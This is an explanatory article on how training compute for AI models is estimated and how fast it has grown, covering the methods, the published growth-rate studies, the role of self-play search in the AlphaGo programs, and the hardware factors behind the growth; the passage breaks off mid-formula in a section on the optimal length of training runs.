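# Why training compute for frontier AI has grown so fast, and the roles of search and human data

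## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train one AI model. Researchers usually list it with data and better algorithms as one of three inputs to AI progress, and it is the easiest of the three to measure. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown roughly tenfold a year since 2012. It has continued to grow severalfold a year.

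Training compute has grown quickly partly because developers bought more and better chips. Another proposed reason is that AI systems began to make their own training examples by searching through large numbers of possible moves or answers, which used more computation and less material made by people. Judging that proposal requires knowing what each published compute total includes, because they do not all include the same things.

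### Parameters, passes and operations

A neural network is a very long formula. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and its output is another list, such as a score for each possible label. The computer multiplies the input numbers by adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums. These steps make up one layer, and the results become the input to the next layer, where the steps are repeated. One run through the formula from input to output is called a forward pass.

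Training means adjusting the parameters. The computer compares the output with the right answer and computes a measure of the error. In the backward pass, it works through the layers from last to first, calculating how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this process with the next examples, usually in batches, for millions or trillions of examples in all.

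Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and the network's design determines how many of each a pass requires, regardless of what the photograph shows. The total computation in a training run is therefore roughly a fixed amount per example times the number of examples. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers held in a format similar to scientific notation. Operations are a better measure than chip-days for comparisons over time, because a chip-day in 2012 involved far less arithmetic than one does now.

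FLOP is an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. OpenAI reported its totals in petaflop/s-days, a unit it compares to the kilowatt-hour. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Two counting conventions matter when comparing figures. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, though some authors count the pair as one. Numerical precision doesn't affect the count, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers.

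### Counting operations and timing chips

Developers often leave the total out of their papers, and outsiders then have to reconstruct it. The appendix to OpenAI's analysis sets out two ways to do this. If a paper describes the network in enough detail, the analyst counts operations directly:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{FLOP per forward pass} \times 3 \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

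An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. The 3 stands for one forward pass plus a backward pass that takes about twice as much compute. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, explains that the backward pass needs two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, a result the previous layer needs for its own calculations. Each takes about as much compute as the forward pass through the layer.

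If the description of the network is too thin for that, the analyst can time the chips instead:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of their advertised peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs), based on its own experience. A later methods page, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. Epoch prefers counting operations where it can, because the hardware method nearly always requires guessing utilisation.

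AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier at the start of OpenAI's series, allows both calculations. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million photographs for 90 epochs, and a forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds:

$$1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 90 \times 0.75 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 3 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

OpenAI's own total from this line is a little lower, $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it rounded the inputs before printing them. For the other method, AlexNet's developers reported five to six days of training on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

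$$2 \times 1.58 \times 10^{12} \times 5.5 \times 86{,}400 \times 0.33 \approx 5.0 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, about 7% above the direct count. OpenAI ran the same cross-check on several other systems:

| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Timing chips (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
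| VGG | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing networks | 22 | 31 |

The widest gap is about 40%. This slightly overstates the agreement, because OpenAI assumed 50% utilisation for DeepSpeech2 instead of its usual 33%. At 33%, the two figures would differ by nearly a factor of two. OpenAI claims only that its estimates should be right "within a factor 2-3", and for systems from before 2012 it aims for the right order of magnitude.

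An error of that size hardly disturbs a trend that spans many orders of magnitude. It does make the estimates useless for ranking two rival models from the same year. Estimates for recent commercial models can be much worse. Epoch AI attaches a 90% confidence band to each entry in its database: within a factor of 3 for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, belongs in the last group, since it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Where even such reports are missing, Epoch sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute it knows. (Nobody should then use those entries to study how compute affects test scores, as Epoch itself warns.)

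Developers can estimate training compute more accurately than outsiders can, because they have the training logs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, allow either of the two methods, but the estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

### The rule for language models

For language models the direct count shrinks to a formula that fits on one line. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next token. In the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. With $N$ parameters, a forward pass therefore costs about $2N$ operations per token, and the backward pass, at twice that, about $4N$. Over $D$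 tokens of training text the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this rule to compare models of many sizes. The rule omits some of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. The omitted part grows with the length of text the model processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their models were large relative to their inputs of 1,024 tokens, but the rule underestimates training compute for models trained on very long documents. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, $N$ counts only those in use.

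Take GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations, or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days in OpenAI's older unit.

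The rule also works for a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B of 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's own training compute budget as $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. For the hardware method, *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, later revised) lists 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and Epoch's 30–50% utilisation, that makes $3.3$ to $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Meta's figure implies utilisation of about 35%, close to what OpenAI had assumed for the small clusters of the previous decade.

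Because compute depends on both model size and the amount of training data, a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same rule to recent open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. That model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. This is more than five times the compute of GPT-3 for a model less than a twentieth of the size, entirely because $D$ is larger.

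### Where the examples come from

Both methods assume the training examples already exist. The main kinds of training differ in who or what produces them.

In supervised learning, people supply both the inputs and the right answers. AlexNet, for example, was trained on photographs that people had labeled. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of making a language model, people supply the text but don't have to label it, because the next token in the text is the right answer. People still write the text, and other people can in effect select it. Kaplan and colleagues trained on about 23 billion tokens from some 20 million web documents, which they found by following links that users of the forum Reddit had posted and that had received at least 3 "karma", Reddit's score for users' votes.

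In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, such as playing a game or solving a mathematics problem, and receives a score instead of the right answer. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning for games, the system plays against a copy of itself. People still write the rules and decide what counts as winning, but the system can learn without examples of games played by people.

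### Updating a model and generating its data

For AlexNet or GPT-3, every operation in the published total went into updating the model. Making the examples had a cost too, but it fell on photographers, labellers and writers, and nobody counts their effort in FLOP. A self-play system has no such supply. It must play its games before it can learn from them, and choosing each move takes forward passes through the network. Its training compute therefore has two parts:

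$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{update}} + C_{\text{generate}}$$

The share of training compute that goes to generating examples, rather than updating the network, varies widely between systems. Training once on one example takes about as much compute as three forward passes. If a system runs its network $k$ times to produce an example and later trains on that example $m$ times, the ratio of generating to updating is $k : 3m$. A language model that writes its own training text needs one forward pass per token, so if it trains on each token once, generation takes a quarter of the total. If it writes ten answers of equal length for every one it keeps, generation takes 10/13 of the total, or 77%. For a game-playing program that evaluates hundreds of positions before each move, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, $k$ is in the hundreds, and almost all of the training compute goes to generating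 examples unless the program reuses each position very heavily.

The two parts affect the need for human data differently. When developers raise total compute tenfold by training a larger model on more text, they have to find that text, and in most cases people must have written it. The total can also rise tenfold because a program considers ten times as many positions before each move, which increases $k$ without requiring more human examples.

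Published totals are inconsistent in how they combine the compute for updating a model with the compute for generating its training data. OpenAI's chart plots AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero on the same axis, although AlexNet's figure covers only updates and AlphaGo Zero's also includes self-play games. For DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, OpenAI counted only the 5 million updates, each on 32 examples, and left out the forward passes the program used to choose its moves. The omission makes little difference because one update takes as much compute as 96 forward passes, so even four moves per update would add only about 4%. DQN played its own games but did not search before moving, so generating its data took little compute.

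Neural Architecture Search used the most compute of any entry in the table above. Google's researchers trained 12,800 candidate networks and compared the results to find a good design. OpenAI's direct count of 22 petaflop/s-days includes all 12,800. Each candidate used only about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of AlexNet's compute, so the published figure almost entirely reflects how widely the researchers searched.

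The European Commission's guidance makes the same distinction. For most general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. To decide whether a model exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes "systemic risk", it counts cumulative compute, including the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The Commission excludes failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score a system's attempts. It also excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, so two developers could train identical models on identical synthetic text and correctly report different totals, depending on whether that text was public.

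## How fast training compute has grown

To measure growth, researchers plot each system's estimated total against the date it appeared and fit a line. They use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each step up the axis multiplies it by ten, and a straight line means growth by the same factor every year:

$$\log_{10} C = a + b\,t$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $t$ is the date in years, and the slope $b$ is the number of factors of ten by which compute grows each year. Compute grows by a factor of $10^b$ a year and doubles every $3.6/b$ months. Some studies report the yearly factor and others the doubling time. Doubling times are easy to misjudge. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than elevenfold in a year, while compute that doubles every 6 months grows fourfold.

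The fitting itself is routine. The published rates differ, sometimes enormously, mostly because researchers chose different systems and different years.

### A two-year doubling, then a 3.4-month one

In a 2019 addendum to its analysis, OpenAI estimated that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. The estimates start with the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. This growth roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The "AI winters", when funding and interest fell, seem to have had little effect on the trend.

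From 2012 the doubling time dropped to 3.4 months. OpenAI's chart for those years runs from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, which used 300,000 times as much compute. That is a little over 18 doublings in 61 months, or about one every 3.4 months. At the older pace, compute would have grown about sixfold in those five years, and a 300,000-fold increase would have taken 36 years. AlexNet used 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

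OpenAI estimated that the large results of 2012 to 2014 used 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute, and those of 2014 to 2016 used 0.1 to 10. Totals went far beyond 10 only in 2016 and 2017, when researchers found methods that could use many more chips at once. OpenAI named three: very large batches, architecture search, and expert iteration, in which a program learns to imitate the moves its own search picks. AlphaGo Zero was the most visible example of these methods. Two of the three involve search, so OpenAI's account already gives search a role in the steepest part of its chart.

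OpenAI said it would be a mistake to be confident that this trend would end soon, but it did not predict that the trend would last. The record for compute used in a single training run barely rose over the next three years.

### The stall after 2018

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, updated OpenAI's chart with the largest training runs of the years since. Compute for the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend line would have required someone to train a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3 by 2021, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between \$0.2 billion and \$1.5 billion. No training run of that size was known.

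If anything, the figure of 100 is low. At the trend's rate, training compute would have doubled twelve times between October 2017 and the spring of 2021. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's actual compute, rather than from the trend line, those doublings give a training run about 2,000 times the size of GPT-3's.

Readers disputed some of Lyzhov's estimates, and their argument over AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, shows how uncertain these numbers can be. Lyzhov had calculated $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. An earlier calculation on the same forum gave $2.4 \times 10^{24}$, which was high enough to roughly fit the old trend. It assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days, each on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Lyzhov thought this assumption came from misreading a blog post, and instead used the figures in DeepMind's later journal article, which were 12 agents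 trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs each. Another reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had mistaken single chips for boards that hold several, and lowered the total to $6 \times 10^{22}$. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists $1.1 \times 10^{23}$.

Estimates of the compute used to train one system span a factor of 40, even though its developer had described the training in a journal. Only the highest estimate fits the 3.4-month doubling trend, and it depends on the least plausible reading.

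### One trend or two

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used more data to try to explain why OpenAI had found a very fast trend and Lyzhov almost none. It covered 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022, compared with 15 on OpenAI's original trend line. Each had to be a learning system that advanced the state of the art and was notable in some other way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or being used in an important product.

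Before 2010, compute in this larger collection doubled every 21 months, close to OpenAI's two years. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months, and for most systems that pace continued to 2022. In late 2015, starting with the first version of AlphaGo, a second group of systems appeared. Large companies trained these systems with roughly a hundred times as much compute as others of the time, and compute within the group doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

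On this reading, OpenAI had drawn one line from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the giant ones of 2017, so part of its slope came from the jump between the two groups. Lyzhov had measured only the period after the jump. The larger dataset is consistent with OpenAI's result for the years OpenAI covered, since a single line through all the dataset's systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, gives a doubling every 3.7 months, but the trend in those years was a poor guide to later growth.

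Sevilla and colleagues aren't confident in their distinction between large and ordinary systems, and they say the difference in growth rates might be noise. They first picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. The slower growth rate for the large group is based on 16 systems, and the interval for its doubling time, 7.7 to 17.1 months, overlaps with the interval for ordinary systems, 4.3 to 9.0 months.

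They also fitted each field separately and found that compute doubled about every 6 months for vision systems and every 5 months for language systems. They found no consistent trend for game-playing systems, where the interval for the 13 systems runs from no growth to more than tenfold growth a year. These 13 came from both large companies and much smaller projects. The lack of a trend matters for any explanation based on self-play, because the systems that best illustrate self-play are game-playing systems.

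### What two Go programs do to the trend

Two of DeepMind's Go programs distort the growth trend. AlphaGo Master, from early 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier model in the 2022 dataset. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used roughly twice as much as Master. No model in that dataset passed AlphaGo Zero until August 2021, although by other estimates GPT-3 had done so in May 2020, with 1.5 to 2 times as much compute.

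These two programs steepen the trend line on a chart that ends in 2018, because they sit near its right-hand edge, and flatten it on a chart that starts in 2016, where they sit near the left-hand edge. Sevilla and colleagues saw the line flatten when they looked only at record-setting models from 2016 to 2022. With the two programs included, record training compute doubled every 8.5 months according to the paper's table, or every year according to its text. Without them, it doubled every 7.5 months, and the line fitted far better. Removing them also raised the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because several later models had used less compute than AlphaGo Zero and so had not counted as records.

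In 2024 Epoch AI did the analysis again. Its database had started out as the dataset for the 2022 paper and by then held 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010. Epoch also changed the definition of a frontier model. Instead of a statistical threshold, it took every model that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It then fitted the growth of these models in three ways, with and without the two Go programs:

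| Fit to frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | With AlphaGo Master and Zero | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 5.26× a year | 5.30× a year |
| A line with a bend: growth after the bend | 3.33× (2.78 to 4.12) | 4.17× (3.58 to 4.86) |
| Two lines with a jump between them: growth after the jump | 4.35× (3.71 to 5.34) | 4.82× (3.80 to 5.99) |

*Figures in brackets are 90% intervals.*

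The Go programs barely affect the estimated growth rate for the whole period. They fall near the middle of the timeline, so they raise a straight trend line with little effect on its slope. They matter more when the line bends at the start of 2018, just after both programs. They pull the line up at the bend, which makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower after. Epoch writes that they "single-handedly warp the trend", so it prefers the estimate without them, 4.2 times a year since 2018, to the 3.3 it gets with them.

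That comparison slightly overstates the Go programs' influence. The fit with a jump can accommodate two unusually large systems without having to flatten the later slope, and it narrows the gap to 4.35 versus 4.82. When the Go programs are in the data, Epoch's appendix rates this fit somewhat better than the bend that produces the 3.3. The definition of "frontier" makes a bigger difference than either program. Applying the 2022 threshold to Epoch's newer data would give 3.7-fold growth a year since 2010 instead of 5.3-fold.

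Epoch left out the Go programs because most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data, which is unusual among modern systems. That is a sensible choice for describing the growth of ordinary training runs, but it makes it harder to judge whether search drove the growth, because it removes two of the clearest cases of search using large amounts of compute.

How much of this compute to count is also unsettled. Epoch AI's table of notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at only $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about 230 times less than the total from OpenAI's chart. The page doesn't explain the difference, but the smaller figure most likely covers only the updates to the network and leaves out the games. Counted that way, AlphaGo Zero wouldn't have been a record, because Google's translation system GNMT, which appeared a year earlier, used ten times as much compute.

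### Why growth slowed around 2018

A single straight line fits the frontier badly, with or without the Go programs in the data. When Epoch AI resampled the data 1,000 times, a line with a bend fit better than a straight line every time. The date of the bend is less certain, and without the Go programs it could fall anywhere between October 2016 and August 2019. In a 2023 analysis that Epoch cites, Lohn used a stricter definition of the frontier (models within 10% of the previous record) and also found slower growth after about 2017.

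Epoch's tentative explanation is a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s researchers used far less computing power in their experiments than they could have. AlexNet's developers, for instance, trained it on two graphics cards. Once it became clear that larger networks gave better results, researchers could scale up quickly by using more of the computing power already available, on clusters that were still small. Beyond about $10^{22}$ FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take time and money to build, so compute could then grow only as fast as the clusters did.

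This would explain why the fastest growth came early and didn't return, since an overhang can be used up only once. It also fits OpenAI's remark in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. It less easily explains AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 with about 15 times the compute at which the wall was supposed to be. Perhaps self-play was a special case, because separate games can run on separate chips with little communication, whereas chips that update a single network must constantly exchange results. Or perhaps Google, DeepMind's parent company, had bigger clusters than everyone else. Epoch says it lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown and isn't confident in its own explanation.

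### Language models reach the frontier

After 2018, language models went from using a middling amount of training compute to using the most. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-1, from June 2018, at $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, about 8,000 times less than OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with $1.9 \times 10^{21}$, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. That is a 17,000-fold increase in under two years, far faster than the 3.4-month doubling trend. But OpenAI was catching up to a level of compute that others had already reached, so growth this fast could last only until it closed the gap.

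Training compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed around the middle of 2020 to about fivefold a year, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.3. Compute for the top models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grew about fivefold a year, and at Meta about sevenfold. For OpenAI's flagship GPT models, the estimate is elevenfold a year, but it is based on only five models and has an interval from 4 to 63.

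Epoch summarised all this as growth of 4 to 5 times a year and tested this rule on known models. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 gives about $1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and fivefold growth gives about $3 \times 10^{25}$. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, is $2.1 \times 10^{25}$. But GPT-4 was among the models Epoch had used to derive the rule, which weakens the test. Someone working in June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier ones. Those rates would have predicted between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a range that includes the GPT-4 estimate but spans almost a factor of nine.

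The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold over that time. A summary of Epoch's findings gives an interval of 4 to 6 times a year. For notable models of every kind since 2010, including many modest academic systems, Epoch reports growth of 4.4 times a year in a headline and 4.7 in the results table below it.

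The studies used different units, so the table below converts each rate into both:

| Study | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | well-known older results | 1959–2012 | about 24 months | 1.4× |
| OpenAI | well-known results with high compute | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | largest training runs | 2018–2021 | over 36 months | under 1.3× |
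| Sevilla and colleagues | all milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | milestone systems of ordinary size | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI | ten largest, without the two Go programs | 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
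| Epoch AI | frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year for more than a decade. The estimates since 2010 agree fairly well on this, except for the two measurements that stop or start at the AlphaGo programs and the estimate for the group of large systems that begins with AlphaGo.

### The old trend carried forward to Grok 4

It is easy to underestimate how far apart a 3.4-month and a 5-month doubling end up. Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the largest in Epoch AI's table, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. It came out almost 93 months after AlphaGo Zero. Had compute gone on doubling every 3.4 months, there would have been 27.3 doublings in that time:

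$$1.5 \times 10^{23} \times 2^{27.3} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{31} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about 50,000 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a difference too large to be explained by any plausible error in either total. If the old trend had continued, a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would have appeared in early 2021.

The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could complete Grok 4's training in about ten days and the extrapolated run in about 1,300 years.

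Training compute grew about 3,300-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, or 2.9 times a year. This rate is lower than the 4 or 5 times a year in the studies only because it starts from AlphaGo Zero. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew 4.2 times a year. It grew 1,600-fold over those 61 months, compared with 300,000-fold over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

### Models without a published total

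All the recent totals for closed models are outside estimates, and Epoch AI says its coverage is limited by what companies make public. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, took $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and it marks this estimate as low-precision.

Even less is known about 2026. The latest model with a training compute total in Epoch AI's table is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by November 2026. Either someone has trained a model at roughly that scale and outsiders can't measure it, or growth in the largest runs has slowed.

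Counting very large models doesn't help either. The first model in Epoch AI's data above $10^{26}$ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected from current trends that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its table of notable models lists three: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Missing disclosures could explain much of the difference, but so could a change in what companies use their compute for. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP to follow the pattern of earlier GPT models.

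An average since 2020 is a poor way to detect a recent change in growth. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the growth in training compute for notable models over the previous 27 months alone. The central estimate was 4.4 times a year, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, so even two years of data could not distinguish a sharp slowdown from a return to the pace of 2012 to 2018. Developers also released more information about models from that 27-month period than they do about new models now.

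Estimates of how many chips each company has can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. These figures limit how large a training run could have been, but they don't show how the company divided its chips among those uses or how long any run lasted. Informal guesses for the largest models of 2026 depend on assumptions about both, and are a little above $10^{27}$ FLOP. That is about a third of what the fivefold trend predicts, a difference well within the error of such guesses.

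## More chips, longer runs, better hardware and more money

The hardware formula for estimating training compute has four factors, so a developer can increase compute by using faster chips, using more of them, running them for longer, or keeping them busier. Dividing the growth among these factors shows what developers had to buy and how long they can keep buying it. It doesn't show what the operations were for, because a chip used for Go self-play and a chip used to update a language model add to the total in the same way.

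### How much each factor contributed

Epoch AI broke the growth in training compute since 2018 into separate factors, using models that were among the ten largest when they came out. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then resampled the models 500 times to get uncertainty intervals.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 |
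| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Product of the three, for models where all are known | 4.27× | 3.58 to 4.93 |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74 to 4.62 |

The factors multiply, so their shares of the growth come from their logarithms:

$$\ln 1.41 + \ln 1.69 + \ln 1.53 = 0.344 + 0.525 + 0.425 = 1.294$$

Dividing each term by the sum gives about 27% for faster chips, 41% for more chips and 33% for longer runs.

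The three separate trends multiply to only 3.65 times a year, less than the 4.17 that Epoch gets from the compute totals. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, because developers disclose different details for different models and each trend is therefore estimated from a different set of models. For the models where Epoch knows all three factors, the product grows 4.27 times a year, and the difference from 4.17 is well within the statistical uncertainty. Utilisation may also have risen, by about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch left it out because it has figures for only 22 models.

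The shares also depend somewhat on which models are included. When the analysis covers the five largest models at any time, instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

Over a longer period, the number of chips matters even more. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards for five or six days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If we use the geometric mean of each range, the number of chips grew about 32,000-fold, the peak speed of each chip 626-fold and the length of the run 22-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these account for 52%, 32% and 16% of the combined increase.

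### Faster chips and coarser numbers

Chips became faster partly because manufacturers fitted more transistors on them and partly because designers built them for a narrower range of tasks. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so chips built for it, such as Google's TPUs, devote much of their area to circuits that multiply whole blocks at once. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the second TPU, from 2017, at 9% of the speed of an H100 and the fourth, from 2021, at 28%.

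Developers also began training with shorter numbers. AlexNet's developers used 32-bit numbers, later developers moved to 16 bits, and Epoch AI believes that major labs now widely use 8-bit formats. Shorter numbers take less work to multiply, just as halving the digits in both numbers in long multiplication leaves about a quarter as many single-digit products to work out. They also take up less memory and travel between chips more quickly. The rounding errors do limited harm, since each update already averages over many examples and only has to move the model in roughly the right direction.

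According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, lower precision cut the power needed for a given amount of training by a factor of eight over ten years, and more efficient hardware cut it by a factor of twelve. The gains from lower precision can't continue for long, because an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values and few bits are left to remove. FLOP counts also don't account for precision, so some of the growth in training compute comes from less exact operations that each use less power.

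### Dividing one run among thousands of chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of more than 500 AI clusters, also attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger clusters. The biggest now have more than 100,000 chips. But doubling the chips doesn't necessarily halve the training time, because they all work on one set of parameters and have to keep exchanging results.

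The simplest way to divide the work is to put a copy of the network on each chip and give each copy a share of the batch. Each chip calculates how its examples would change every parameter. The chips then average their results, and every copy makes the same update. The amount of data a chip sends depends on the number of parameters and hardly at all on how many examples it processed. Splitting the batch among more chips therefore reduces the arithmetic each one does between exchanges but barely changes how much it sends.

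Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, in batches of 15 million, which makes a million updates. If 1,500 copies of the network share each batch, each copy processes 10,000 tokens per update. With 15,000 copies, each processes only 1,000, and the chips may spend more time exchanging results than computing them. The developer can restore the balance by making the batches ten times larger, but then the network gets only 100,000 updates. Larger batches make each update more accurate, but only up to a certain size. Beyond that limit, further examples barely improve the update, so the extra chips contribute little. Methods for training with very large batches raised the limit, which is why OpenAI listed them among the causes of the jump in compute after 2016.

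Large networks also don't fit on one chip. At 16 bits each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an H100, and training needs several times more for intermediate results. Developers therefore split the network as well as the batch. They can divide the multiplications within a layer among several chips, but the chips must then combine partial results at every layer, which requires very fast links between neighbouring chips. They can also assign successive layers to different groups of chips, as on an assembly line. This needs less communication, but some groups sit idle while the line fills and empties. The largest runs combine all these methods.

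Connecting the servers in a cluster is expensive. Cottier and colleagues assume that the network accounts for about 19% of a cluster's price, and slightly more above 4,096 chips because the network then needs a third layer of switches.

All this applies to updating the network. When a method spends most of its compute generating examples, as self-play does, a developer can add chips much more easily, though the examples still have to be useful for training.

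### Why very long runs don't pay

A developer without enough chips can let the ones it has run for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, showed why this stops being worthwhile. Imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants a model by time $T$ and has to choose a starting time $S$. A later start means better chips for the same money but less time to run them. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate $g$, the computation that each dollar buys by the deadline is proportional to

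$$e^{gS}\,(T - S)$$

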